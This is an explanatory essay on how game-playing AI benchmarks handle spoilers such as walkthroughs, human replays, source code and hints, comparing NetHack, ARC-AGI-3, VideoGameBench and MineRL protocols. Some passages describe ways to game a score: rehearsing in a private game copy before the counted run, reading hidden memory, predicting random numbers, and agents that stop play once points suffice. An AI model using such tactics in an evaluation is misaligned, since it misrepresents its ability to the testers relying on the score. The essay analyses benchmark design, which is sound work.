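# Spoiling in game-playing AI benchmarks: source code, human replays and hints

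## What spoiling means and why it matters for a test

A game-playing benchmark tests how well a computer program plays a game. Games suit this purpose because they have fixed rules and a clear result, and playing them well seems to require abilities that matter elsewhere, such as exploring, planning and learning from mistakes. Spoiling means using information about the particular game that the program did not get by playing it under the test's rules. This information could be a walkthrough, a recording of someone else's win, a copy of the game's source code, or a hint from the programmer about where to find a key.

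Two programs can reach the same ending of a game with the same score, one by working out the solution and the other by reading it. Whether reading the solution makes a win worthless or only changes what the win shows depends on what information the program received, when it received it, and what its makers said about the result.

### The parts of a test

NetHack, a free dungeon game first released in 1987, is a good place to learn the vocabulary. The player guides a hero, shown as an @ sign on a screen of text, down more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then back out and through five final levels to offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending. A hero who dies stays dead, and the next game takes place in a new dungeon, according to the official Guidebook, *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2026).

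*The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, turned the game into a test for AI. The program that chooses the moves is the agent, and the game it plays in is the environment. At every step the environment sends the agent an observation: a map of 21 by 79 symbols, the hero's statistics, such as health and hunger, the latest message, and a list of what the hero is carrying. The agent then chooses one of 93 actions, 16 for movement and 77 for commands such as eating, kicking and praying. One game from start to finish is an episode. The game's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed and the same actions reproduce the same game.

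Testers then reduce the episodes to a score. Küttler and colleagues ask them to average NetHack's in-game points over 1,000 episodes on seeds the agent has not seen. Points rise with depth, kills and gold, so they track early progress fairly well, but an expert can win the game with a low score. They would call NetHack solved only when an agent wins ten times in a row, without retries, on unseen seeds and with a randomly chosen hero.

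A language model reads and writes text but cannot press a key, so it also needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that shows the model the game, stores its memory, offers it tools and sends its actions. For Minecraft, Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) needed a harness in which agents could observe, reason, remember, act, send messages, and write and run scripts. A programmer who knows the game can build some of that knowledge into any of these functions. A model can also be the programmer. According to Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built its own harness and won NetHack in September 2026 with access to the source code.

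A test's protocol is easy to confuse with its information condition. The protocol is the set of written rules, which cover what the agent may see, do, use and know, and how testers score it. The information condition is the full set of inputs that the agent actually had during development, training and the run, and it can include an input that determined the result but that the protocol doesn't mention.

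### Where the word comes from

In ordinary speech, a spoiler gives away an ending. NetHack players gave the word a more technical sense very early. Stephen Marino edited a "Spoilers" reference manual dated December 1987, five months after the game's release, and Stephenson (1988) posted it to the Usenet discussion network in *NetHack 2.3 Update Pt. 03 of 12*. Its cover page refers anyone who wants to learn "strictly from experience" to the ordinary guide, so each way of playing already had its own document.

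NetHackWiki's *Spoiler* defines a spoiler as a file "documenting the behaviour of the game in great detail", and counts the whole wiki as one. *The Nethack Spoilers* (Waterman, 1993) drew on play, newsgroups, long experience, source code and "general hearsay". The source code is the richest of these sources, since anyone may read it. Players call reading it "source diving" (NetHackWiki, *Source diving*), and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes it as practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts.

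NetHack players mostly don't consider spoiling to be cheating. One player's page, *Play NetHack* (2008), describes learning about the game from outside it as spoiling, not cheating. NetHackWiki's *Cheating* reports some argument over spoilers but broad acceptance, on the grounds that reading about a danger is far from surviving it. The page lists two practices as "definitely cheating": save scumming, which means copying the save file to restore the hero after a disaster, and abuse of the random number generator. The protocol of Küttler and colleagues makes nearly the same distinction. It doesn't restrict training, but it forbids save scumming and manipulation of the random numbers at test time.

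*The NetHack Docs* sorts the game's own files into manuals that everyone can read, data files whose entries a player can look up from inside the game, and data files that a player cannot look up that way. Files of the last kind are "definitely spoilers". Looking up in-game entries one at a time is fine, but reading them from top to bottom might count as spoiling, even though the text is the same.

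Winning without spoilers is possible, and Nodine (2010), in *NJAFAP*, left the first well-documented case. It took roughly 1,700 games over four years and three months. Nodine did not count the Guidebook, text inside the game, or notes from earlier games as spoilers. But a friend had suggested trying the Valkyrie, a sturdy kind of hero, and the winning hero was a Valkyrie. Was the win still unspoiled? Nodine offered three standards:

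- The player never seeks outside information, though others may let some slip.
- The player never receives any, which is close to impossible for anyone who talks to other players.
- In the one run that counts, the player uses nothing that came from outside.

Nodine claimed to have met the standards of never seeking spoilers and of the clean single run, but not that of total isolation. Another player, Kristoffer Björkman, greatly admired the achievement but objected that about 170 of the 1,700 games were in wizard mode, a debugging mode with unlimited powers. He thought that touring the late game this way took much away from discovering it at real risk. Nodine replied that no existing standard forbade it. Both had a point, since nobody had written down whether debug mode counts as playing.

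### Three routes to good play

An agent can get good at a game by learning from play, that is, from its own actions and their results, without records of anyone else's games. This tends to take a huge amount of practice. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes an engine for the card game *Slay the Spire* whose neural network began with almost no knowledge of how the game works. The engine played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, and then won 90 of 100 sample games. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent trained from scratch that took 20 billion steps to reach 71% of the highest possible return in Craftax, a survival game for AI research.

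Imitation learning skips much of that by training an agent to choose the actions that human players chose in recorded games. Küttler and colleagues counted over five million recorded NetHack games on one public server. An agent trained on such games need not starve to find out that praying can help a hungry hero. Meta AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that human players often turn to the wiki. Training on their games therefore gives the agent some of the wiki's spoilers indirectly.

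The remaining kind of spoiling uses the game's code. An agent or its programmer can read the source to learn the exact rules, inspect the running program's memory to see information not shown on screen, or work out the state of the random number generator to predict the dice rolls. According to NetHackWiki, a determined NetHack player can use this last method to get unlimited wishes from a fountain.

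Real systems combine these routes. Amber Eye's network learned its strategy from play, but before each move the engine also searches through up to 262,000 positions. This search needs a simulator, a program that already contains the rules of *Slay the Spire*. The engine has no access to the seed or the state of the random numbers, so it cannot look up the next card. Amber Eye can fairly be said to have learned its strategy from its own games, but it did not work out the rules by playing.

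### Four questions to ask of any input

Words like "help" and "cheating" are too blunt for cases like these. It is more useful to ask of each input:

1. What does it contain?
2. When does it arrive: in development, in training or during the run?
3. Who supplies it?
4. How specific is it to this game?

Spoilers range from a vague tip to a complete list of moves, and NetHack's fall between the two. Küttler and colleagues note that because the dungeon is random, these spoilers explain how monsters and objects behave and cannot be a step-by-step guide. For example, Medusa's gaze kills at once, and a player who has read the spoilers knows to cover the hero's eyes with a towel or hold up a mirror. The hero still needs the towel or mirror, and has to cross the water around Medusa's island and avoid the kraken in it.

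Information that enters before the run is hard to trace later. A programmer may read the wiki during development and write a routine for Medusa, so the agent benefits from a text it never received. This is why Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report any action sequences they coded by hand. Recordings used in training affect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can simply look them up there. A walkthrough that the agent opens during the run is easier to trace because it appears in the log.

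Information about a game can come from the game itself, the tester, the agent's maker or the agent. Nodine learned from a fortune cookie in NetHack how to make holy water. That was part of playing the game, but the same sentence from a friend would have been a spoiler. Notes that an agent writes about its own earlier attempts are not spoilers either, if the test protocol allows those attempts.

An input is game-specific if somebody made it with knowledge of the game under test, and game-general if it works unchanged on games its makers never saw. For example, a blank notebook for the agent is game-general, but one that comes with the advice "never look at Medusa" is game-specific.

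### Twelve doors

The differences can be counted in a small invented game with 12 rooms in a row. Each room has four doors, marked with a sun, a moon, a star and a key, and only one door is correct. The player picks one door in each room and learns only at the end whether all 12 choices were correct. An agent that picks at random succeeds on average once in 4^12 = 16,777,216 tries.

(The silence until the end does most of the work here. If a wrong door ended the attempt at once, an agent with a memory could cross doors off one by one. It would fail at most three times per room, 36 times in all, and win by the 37th attempt without any spoiler.)

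Now suppose somebody gives the agent a hint to take the sun in the first six rooms. It has six moves left to guess, and a guess succeeds once in 4^6 = 4,096 tries, so one line of text has made the game 4,096 times easier. The agent needs only one try if it has a recording of a winner's key presses ("second door, fourth door, first door" and so on) or the source code, which lists the right symbol for every room.

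Then the testers shuffle the symbols among the doors for every game. The recording no longer helps. Its first key press still opens the second door, but the sun may now be on the third, and the chance that all 12 presses are right is back to one in 16,777,216. The hint helps as much as before because it identifies the door by its symbol, not its position. The code still lets the agent win on the first try, since the agent can read the right symbol in the code and find it on the screen.

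A harsher shuffle also makes a new random choice of which symbol is right in each room, with nothing on the screen to show it, so the hint becomes useless too. An agent can learn from the code how the game chooses the symbols, but not which ones it chose, unless the agent also has the seed.

| Input | Fixed layout | Symbols change doors | Right symbols change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
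| Hint for six rooms | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Recorded key presses | 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Source code | 1 | 1 | 16,777,216 (with the seed: 1) |

*Average number of tries per win for an agent that uses the input and guesses the rest.*

The recording does poorly only because it contains nothing but key presses. If it had also shown the winner's screen, a clever agent could have noticed that the winner kept choosing the sun and done the same in the shuffled game. Human replays of NetHack can be useful for the same reason, even though every dungeon is different.

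Shuffling also exposes agents that nobody spoiled but that have partly learned a route from their own play. Küttler and colleagues trained agents on a limited number of NetHack seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on few seeds did well in the dungeons they had practised in and poorly in new ones, and the gap was small only with 1,000 or more training seeds.

### What an input invalidates

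Suppose an agent with the recording wins the fixed version of the twelve-door game. The score is correct, and it shows that the agent can reproduce a list of 12 moves. It is no evidence that the agent can discover a hidden sequence, because the recording supplied the sequence. A win with the hint is some evidence that the agent can apply written advice, an ability that the game couldn't test without the hint.

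An input invalidates a claim, rather than a score, when it supplies what the claim says the agent can do. The same input can therefore invalidate one claim but not another, so careful researchers state in the claim which inputs their agents had. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, say that their agents finished the game with only the standard version of Mineflayer, a code library for Minecraft bots, and without "pre-scouted seeds or other game-specific tools written by humans". Mineflayer is itself game-specific, but it doesn't invalidate the claim because the claim names it. A map of the dragon's lair from an earlier visit would have invalidated it. Benchmark designers can instead choose the claim first and then decide which inputs to allow. *TextQuests* (Center for AI Safety, 2025), a set of 25 classic text adventures, bars external tools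 because it is meant to measure self-contained problem-solving.

This standard may seem too forgiving, since any score is valid if the claim made for it is narrow enough. That does little harm for a single result, because a claim like "reproduced 12 moves" is plainly modest. It becomes a problem when different agents are ranked together. A ranking shows only a name and a number, so readers assume the same claim for every agent. They can compare the scores fairly only if every agent had the same inputs or the ranking lists each agent's inputs next to its score.

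## How test rules say what an agent may use

To make a ranking fair, a protocol would have to settle ten points:

- what the agent observes: the screen, a text version of it, or data from inside the game
- which actions it can take
- which tools it has, such as a code interpreter or a pathfinder
- whether it can reach the internet during the run
- whether its makers may train it on human play
- whether the agent or its makers may have seen the game before
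- how many attempts it gets
- how much time, money or computing power it may use
- what its makers must disclose
- what happens to anyone who breaks the rules

Rules about human data and prior exposure are the hardest to enforce because they cover what developers did in the months before the test. A tester can ask developers to promise that they followed the rules, inspect their code, retrain their agents from scratch, or hide the games so nobody can prepare for them.

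### ARC Prize's official test

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run tests of abstract reasoning. It launched ARC-AGI-3, its first test made of games, in March 2026. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch report, a player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. At launch, the prompt for models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covered only the format of the reply.

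The main principle of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is equal information. The foundation tries to put people and machines through the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". The human testers are therefore people who have never played the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that the foundation counted only each person's first run, because a second run would partly measure memory. It still could not rule out that some people had practised anonymously before logging in, so it planned controlled sessions for the real baselines.

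Tools, including code execution, are off by default. If ARC Prize switches one on, it lists the tool in a public configuration file. Web search stays off because a model's queries could leak details of an unpublished game onto the web and spoil it for later models, even though the model would find no walkthrough there. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model may use tools on the company's servers, where the tester can't see them. The rule therefore covers only the tools ARC Prize provides.

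The games come in three tiers. Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize shows the 55 semi-private games to models only during official tests, and model companies must agree to keep no data from them. ARC Prize calls these games semi-private because it still expects some leakage over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the 55 fully private games, which ARC Prize reserves for its prize competition.

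Hidden games prevent an agent's makers from preparing for a particular game, but not from preparing for this kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* defines task-specific overfitting as building an agent with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. It defines domain-specific overfitting as building an agent for ARC-AGI-3 in general, for example by training it on thousands of artificial lookalikes or writing ARC strategies into its harness. The foundation wants to keep both off its official leaderboard, which is meant to show how models handle problems nobody prepared them for.

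ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data, so its policy uses revenue instead. A company's model service must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify, on the theory that a product with so many customers cannot be too closely fitted to one test. This seems a weak safeguard, because a company could serve millions of customers and still train on many lookalike games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests.

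A separate rule covers the harness. ARC Prize ruled out any harness at launch, but now has two official ones. The Standard harness is a minimal setup that is the same for all models and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features. ARC Prize rightly labels the results separately, since the scores can differ widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with the two harnesses.

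The policy also limits an official run to $10,000 and counts a single run without averaging. The Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, and ARC Prize published them without mentioning the limit. This probably did no harm, but a reader who relied on the written rules would underestimate the budget by a factor of two to five.

ARC Prize publishes replays of each ARC-AGI-3 run, so anyone can see what the model did. If it suspects that somebody has targeted the hidden games or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates with advice from an independent academic panel. It may then remove the result, publicly announce that it was invalid, and bar the offender, permanently if necessary. This is harsher than restating what the score shows, but it suits a leaderboard, which has no room to explain that a model had seen the games.

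### The same test as an open competition

ARC Prize also ran ARC-AGI-3 as a contest on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions, with quite different rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for a perfect score. Entrants submitted a program, and Kaggle ran it on hidden games without internet access. This excluded models such as GPT and Claude, which run on their makers' servers. It also made leaks much less likely than in the official test, which sends the games to those servers.

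Entrants could prepare largely as they liked. ARC Prize's *Actions* and the related documentation let them download the public games, including the source code, and play them at about 2,000 frames per second. The documentation also provides a sample agent whose prompt contains the rules of one game, and warns that this agent will not generalise.

The competition also welcomed hand-written knowledge. ARC Prize (2026), announcing the first round of interim prizes, described a second-placed agent called Reki that had hardcoded rules for where to click when exploring, with a preference for small, button-like shapes in rare colours. This would count as domain-specific overfitting on the official leaderboard, but it was good engineering in the competition, where the rules had to work on games that their author had never seen.

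It is unclear whether such knowledge helped much. Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The team found that hand-made tools hurt its model, which did better when it improvised its own code. The third-placed entrant found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard results well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, described an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and wrote the confirmed ones to a file. Most of the effort seems to have gone into meeting the budget clause, since Frieder had to compress a 176-billion-parameter model to run on a single graphics card for nine hours.

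In return for this freedom, the competition demanded much more disclosure. ARC Prize required entrants to publish their code under a permissive licence before they received their official private scores. Anyone can therefore read a winning agent's code to check for spoilers, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6 Astra.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A protocol also decides how much a spoiler is worth, through its scoring. ARC-AGI-3 uses Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), which compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

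level score = (h / a)^2

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent took. A level the agent fails scores zero, and no level can score more than 1.15. To find *h*, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. With an even number of players it takes the slower of the middle two, so third place out of four.

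Later levels count for more. The score for a game with *n* levels is

game score = (1 × S1 + 2 × S2 + ... + n × Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

where S1 is the score for level 1, and so on. The total is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has three levels, with human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent completes the first level in 10 actions and the second in 40, and fails the third. Its level scores are (10/10)^2 = 1, (20/40)^2 = 0.25 and 0. The levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3, so the game score is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6 = 1.5/6 = 25%. A second rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here (1 + 2)/6 = 50%, which doesn't change this agent's score.

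An agent that completed all three levels with twice the human number of actions would also get 25%, so the score alone doesn't show whether an agent was stuck or slow.

Suppose somebody had told the first agent the trick to level 2, so that it needed 20 actions instead of 40. Its total score would double to 50%, even though it would still fail the last level. Because of the square, halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score until the cap applies. RHAE counts the actions an agent spends on exploration as well as execution, so a good hint raises the score by removing the need to explore.

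RHAE counts only actions in the game itself, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent with a private copy of the game could fail in it a thousand times, then play the official game once without a mistake and get full marks. So RHAE measures learning efficiency only if the rest of the protocol keeps such copies and other spoilers away from the agent.

The human baseline is a choice as well. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level and then, in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, switched to the median so that one lucky run would matter less. Imagine four players who needed 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent that needs 24. Under the old rule the agent scores (12/24)^2 = 25%, and under the new one (20/24)^2 = 69%, for exactly the same play. (The cap is unclear too. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score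 of 1.32, while the text around it limits the score to 1.15.)

The forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that the metric guarantees high scores for humans, penalizes anything below them and comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. This is partly right, because players who give up drop out of the baseline and a game qualifies even if only two of ten testers finish it, so "the median human" is the median of those who succeeded. But "yes-or-no" overstates it, since an agent that uses twice the baseline still gets a quarter of the marks, and the baseline is no longer close to the best player.

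### VideoGameBench: the screen and the controls

ARC Prize can hide its games because it makes them. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial games from the 1990s, such as *Doom II*, *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening* and *Pokémon Crystal*, and walkthroughs for these are widely available online. Its rules therefore focus on what the harness may pass to the model during the run.

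The model gets the raw screen image and a basic description of the game's goal and controls. It may keep notes and start again after losing. The rules prohibit further hints, anything drawn over the image, data from the game's memory, and human help during play. Zhang and colleagues had in mind the public project *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, in which the harness marked which tiles the hero could walk on and kept a map read from the game's memory, and the developer sometimes gave the model direct instructions. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* with this help. Under the stricter rules, the same model did not reach the first checkpoint of the very similar *Pokémon Crystal*.

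Seven of VideoGameBench's ten test games are public. The other three are secret and run on a private server, to reward agents that can cope with unfamiliar games. A run may last up to 20 times as long as a recorded walkthrough, so the limit for *Link's Awakening* is almost 35 hours. VideoGameBench Lite, a variant, pauses the game while the model thinks, since slow models otherwise act on a situation that has already passed.

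Zhang and colleagues used walkthroughs only for scoring. They took pictures of milestones from YouTube videos and compared them with the agent's screen to measure its progress. The agent never saw these pictures, so they were not spoilers.

The baseline agent's prompts go well beyond goals and controls. The *Pokémon* prompt explains that water beats fire and that buildings with red roofs heal the player's Pokémon for free. The *Doom II* prompt describes what doors look like, and the *Civilization* prompt recommends exploring at the start. A NetHack player would call all of these mild spoilers.

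Some of the information was also wrong. The prompt for *Pokémon Crystal* tells the model that it starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle, which is the opening of the earlier games *Red* and *Blue*. *Crystal* starts in a different town with three different Pokémon. Zhang and colleagues report that the prompt for the PC games also described a red grid over the screen that was not there. The models thus received both more and less information than the protocol specified. This can hardly have inflated the results, because the best model of 2025 completed only 0.48% of the benchmark. If a model could finish the games, researchers would have to measure how much the tips helped.

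### The NetHack Challenge: bring the wiki

By contrast, the organisers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge invited entrants to build an agent "using any external information you'd like" (AIcrowd, *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*), with any method and any amount of training. Learned agents and hand-coded bots competed in the same overall ranking, with additional prizes for the best agent with a neural network, the best without one, and the best from an academic or independent team.

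AIcrowd's *NetHack Competition Official Rules* restricted agents only during evaluation. An agent had to observe and act through the NetHack Learning Environment, the interface by Küttler and colleagues. It could not access the running NetHack program in any other way, such as by reading hidden parts of the map from memory, or connect to anything outside the test. Entrants could still use spoilers, such as the NetHack wiki, if they included a copy with the agent beforehand.

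To enforce this, the organisers kept each agent in a separate container from the game, and the two exchanged only observations and actions. Entrants in the final phase also had to submit their source code privately and describe how they had built the agent. The organisers could disqualify a team for improper interaction with the game.

In the final phase each agent played 4,096 games with random heroes. The organisers ranked agents first by number of wins, then by median score. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that no agent came close to winning the game. Hand-coded bots took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Its makers used NetHack's source code and data on the wiki to calculate combat damage. They also wrote routines that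 made it pray when faint with hunger and never hit a floating eye, a monster that paralyses anyone who hits it.

The best neural entry, RAPH, was largely hand-coded. It used a trained network for fighting, while fixed rules decided when to fight and controlled most of its other actions. The label "best agent using a neural network" was accurate under the rules, but it could easily suggest that the agent had learned to play NetHack.

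AutoAscend's victory shows that people who knew NetHack well could write better bots than other people could train with the methods of 2021. It doesn't show that AutoAscend could discover how to survive, and nobody claimed that it could. The rules had allowed every input in advance, so none of them invalidated the result. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might go further and encourage agents to use the wiki, read the source code or learn from recorded human games.

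The scoring led some agents to stay on the first levels of the dungeon or stop playing once they had enough points, which no rule about inputs could have prevented. This protected the median score but did not bring the agents close to the Amulet.

### Complete rules and human recordings

General Game Playing reveals even more about the game but is still a worthwhile test. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes a competition in which each program receives the complete rules, written in a formal language, just before the match. The rules state the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of every move and the conditions for winning. Each program has a fixed time to study them and then a fixed time per move.

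In ARC-AGI-3, a file of the game's rules would spoil the whole game, because the task is to find out the rules. In General Game Playing it spoils nothing, because the task is to play well from the rules alone. Knowing in advance which game is coming would be a spoiler there, since a programmer could then build in a strategy. Organisers therefore choose games that entrants don't know in advance, and can replace the meaningful words in the rules with nonsense. A program might recognise chess from the word "bishop", but if that word is replaced with "glorp", it has to work out what the piece can do.

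*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which agents had to find a diamond in Minecraft. The organisers gave entrants a dataset of over 60 million recorded steps of human play and encouraged them to train on it, but limited agents to 8 million steps of practice in the game itself. The rules allowed imitation learning but banned hand-coding, the approach that won the NetHack Challenge. An agent had to learn how to get a diamond and could not follow a programmer's script.

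To enforce the ban, the organisers retrained each final-round entry from scratch on their own computers, so a team could not submit a network that it had secretly trained for longer. In 2020 they also scrambled the agent's inventory data and actions into unlabelled lists of numbers. A program can still learn from these lists, but a programmer can no longer write rules such as "if you have wood, make planks".

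A year later, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, added a track that allowed any solution, including hand-coded ones. They did this mainly to attract newcomers, but it also served as the experiment this comparison needs. Entrants in the open track obtained a diamond, while those in the restricted track improved on earlier learning methods. Both tracks had the same goal, but a diamond in the open track could come from a programmer's knowledge of Minecraft, whereas one in the restricted track would have had to come from learning.

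| Test | What the agent learns about the game | Allowed in preparation | Barred during the run | Main limits | How testers check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, official | That it should win | General training; no building for this test | Undeclared tools, web search | One run, $10,000 on paper | Hidden games, replays, exclusion |
| ARC-AGI-3, Kaggle | Whatever general advice entrants build in | Training, hand-coding, study of public games | Internet | About nine hours on one graphics card | Hidden games, published code |
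| VideoGameBench | Goal and controls, in practice also tips | No limits on the model's training | Overlays, game memory, human help | 20 times the length of a walkthrough | Three secret games |
| NetHack Challenge | Anything, including the wiki | Anything | Outside connections, direct access to the program | 30 minutes per game | Separate containers, code inspection |
| General Game Playing | The complete rules | General strategy | Human help | A clock for study and for each move | Unfamiliar games, scrambled words |
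| MineRL, restricted track | What it learns from recordings and practice | Supplied human recordings; no hand-coding | Scripted behaviour | 8 million practice steps | Retraining, scrambled data |

*Rules of six game tests, simplified.*

### Two proposals for common standards

Researchers have tried to replace this variety with something more uniform. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) looked at claims that machines had beaten humans at games and asked what would make such a contest fair. They distinguished six kinds of fairness: whether both sides perceive the game in the same way, can act in the same way and at the same speed, and have the same amount of practice, knowledge of the game, computing power, and common sense about the world outside it. They doubted that a machine could ever meet a human on equal terms in all six respects.

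ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well by this list. People and models have the same actions, neither side has seen the game, and nobody explains the rules to either. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge should matter little. Perception differs, since people see colours while an agent can receive the grid as numbers. Computing power isn't equal in any sense, though ARC Prize publishes what each run costs. Practice is the most doubtful item, because models, unlike people, have trained on a large part of the internet, and ARC Prize can't tell how many similar games that material included.

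The other tests mostly don't attempt this kind of fairness. Zhang and colleagues had a person play the first levels of a few games through the model's interface, but only to check that the interface worked. The NetHack Challenge compared programs with each other, so the gap between a bot and a human hardly mattered.

Volz and Naujoks (2020) had a more modest aim in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*. They pointed out that game researchers had no standard way to report results and proposed guidelines that would give readers enough information to compare different kinds of AI without bias. These guidelines don't require equal inputs, so they are much easier to adopt. A hand-coded bot and a trained network can both follow them, although the two could never satisfy the same rule about human knowledge.

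Current benchmarks follow the idea only in part. They are good at publishing what happened in a run. ARC Prize publishes replays and configuration files, and Zhang and colleagues printed their prompts in full, which is the only reason anyone can notice the wrong Pokémon. The benchmarks are worse at showing how much a result would vary. ARC Prize counts one run, and Zhang and colleagues could afford only one per game, though they checked three games and found little variation. The NetHack Challenge shows variation much better, with 4,096 games per agent, partly because a hand-coded bot costs almost nothing to run.

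The rules are weakest on disclosure of what developers knew. The NetHack Challenge asked finalists to describe how they had built and trained their agents, but let them decide how much detail to give. ARC Prize's competition receives the agent's code, which can show a rule about button-like shapes but not which games the developer studied before writing it. None of these protocols requires developers to list the walkthroughs, source files and human recordings they used to build an agent.

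## Reading the game's code and internal state

A developer can read a game's source files to learn its rules. An agent or its maker can also use the game's internals to look up facts that the screen hides, run a private copy of the game, or predict its random numbers. Each use replaces a different part of playing, so knowing only that an agent had the code isn't enough to tell what its win shows.

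### Four uses of a game's internals

Suppose a NetHack hero is close to death and carries one unidentified ruby potion. NetHack shuffles its potion colours for every game, so a ruby potion may heal the hero in one game and put them to sleep in the next.

A player who has read the source code knows which kinds of potion exist, how common each kind is and what it does. This replaces discovery, because the player doesn't need to have drunk dozens of potions in earlier games to find out, but it doesn't reveal which kind the ruby potion is in the current game. A program that reads hidden state from the running game's memory can find that ruby means healing this time. This replaces perception and inference, because the program doesn't need to notice clues and draw conclusions from them.

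A private copy replaces risk. The agent drinks the potion in the copy first, and if the hero dies there, the real hero is unharmed. But the copy has to match the real game. A freshly started copy has its own shuffled colours, so it is good for practising fights and useless for testing this particular potion. (Rewinding a saved game has much the same benefit without a second copy.)

A healing potion restores a random number of health points, and whether an adjacent monster's attack hits also depends on a random number. A player normally has to weigh these chances, but an agent that can predict the random numbers knows both results in advance and does not have to.

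A mismatch between a game's hidden state and what players see can go unnoticed for a very long time. *Infidel goes wild* (Plotkin, 2026) describes a bug in *Infidel*, a text adventure that Infocom published in 1983. The bug is extremely hard to detect by playing, and Plotkin believes nobody had noticed it before because nobody had played the game with the equivalent of a debugger that shows its memory.

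A game's source code contains its bugs as well as its rules. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model found a bug in NetHack 5 that let players duplicate valuable items, an exploit no manual would have listed.

### GPT-6 Astra wins NetHack

Until 2026, language models played NetHack very poorly. BALROG, a set of game tests for language models, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment* and scores progress in it from 0% at the start to 100% for winning. The best of the early models, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% over five dungeons. The best single run, by a Google model, reached the third level.

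In January 2026, Kenny described in *Vaguely Aligned* a new harness for language models, which Kenny had built after years of playing NetHack without winning. At the time, Kenny was convinced that a model could win only with a perfect interface, carefully designed by hand. Astra then won with a harness it made itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the harness's code.

Kenny reports that Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 through a text terminal on Hardfought, a public game server, as a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, finishing on 21 September after 37,140 game turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no language model had won before.

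Kenny describes the information condition as "open book, including the source", so Astra could look up the exact rules instead of learning them by dying. For example, a NetHack player can learn from the source how low a hero's health must be before a god treats a prayer as an emergency, and how long to wait before praying again. Most players learn this from other players or from a few prayers that get them killed.

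Astra could not learn the map of its dungeon, or what a ruby potion did in that game, from the source code. The game ran on somebody else's server, and Astra had to explore it through the terminal like any other player. It also had to apply what it had read. A model can explain a monster's abilities well and still walk into the monster, and Kenny considers applying the knowledge the real difficulty.

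The size of the code is another obstacle. *The Teleport Contest* (2026), which announces a competition to translate NetHack into another programming language, counts 442,901 lines in the newer version 5.0. The code contains the rules for almost any situation but no instructions for winning, because the programmers never needed to write any.

Ryan and colleagues, who work for the software-testing company Antithesis, group the win with earlier wins by bots as "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly heroes. The criticism is mostly fair, because the Valkyrie is among the easiest heroes and one win in three attempts falls far short of what Küttler and colleagues would call solving the game. However, Antithesis has a product to promote, and its own system searches for a winning path instead of playing one life through.

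This objection is about how reliably Astra can win, though, and would apply equally if Astra had never opened a source file. How much the source helped is a separate question, and three attempts aren't enough to answer it. Someone would have to run the same model in the same harness for many games with the source and many without. The difference might be small, since a model trained on much of the web has probably already read a good deal about NetHack.

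### SWAGGINZZZ and the dice

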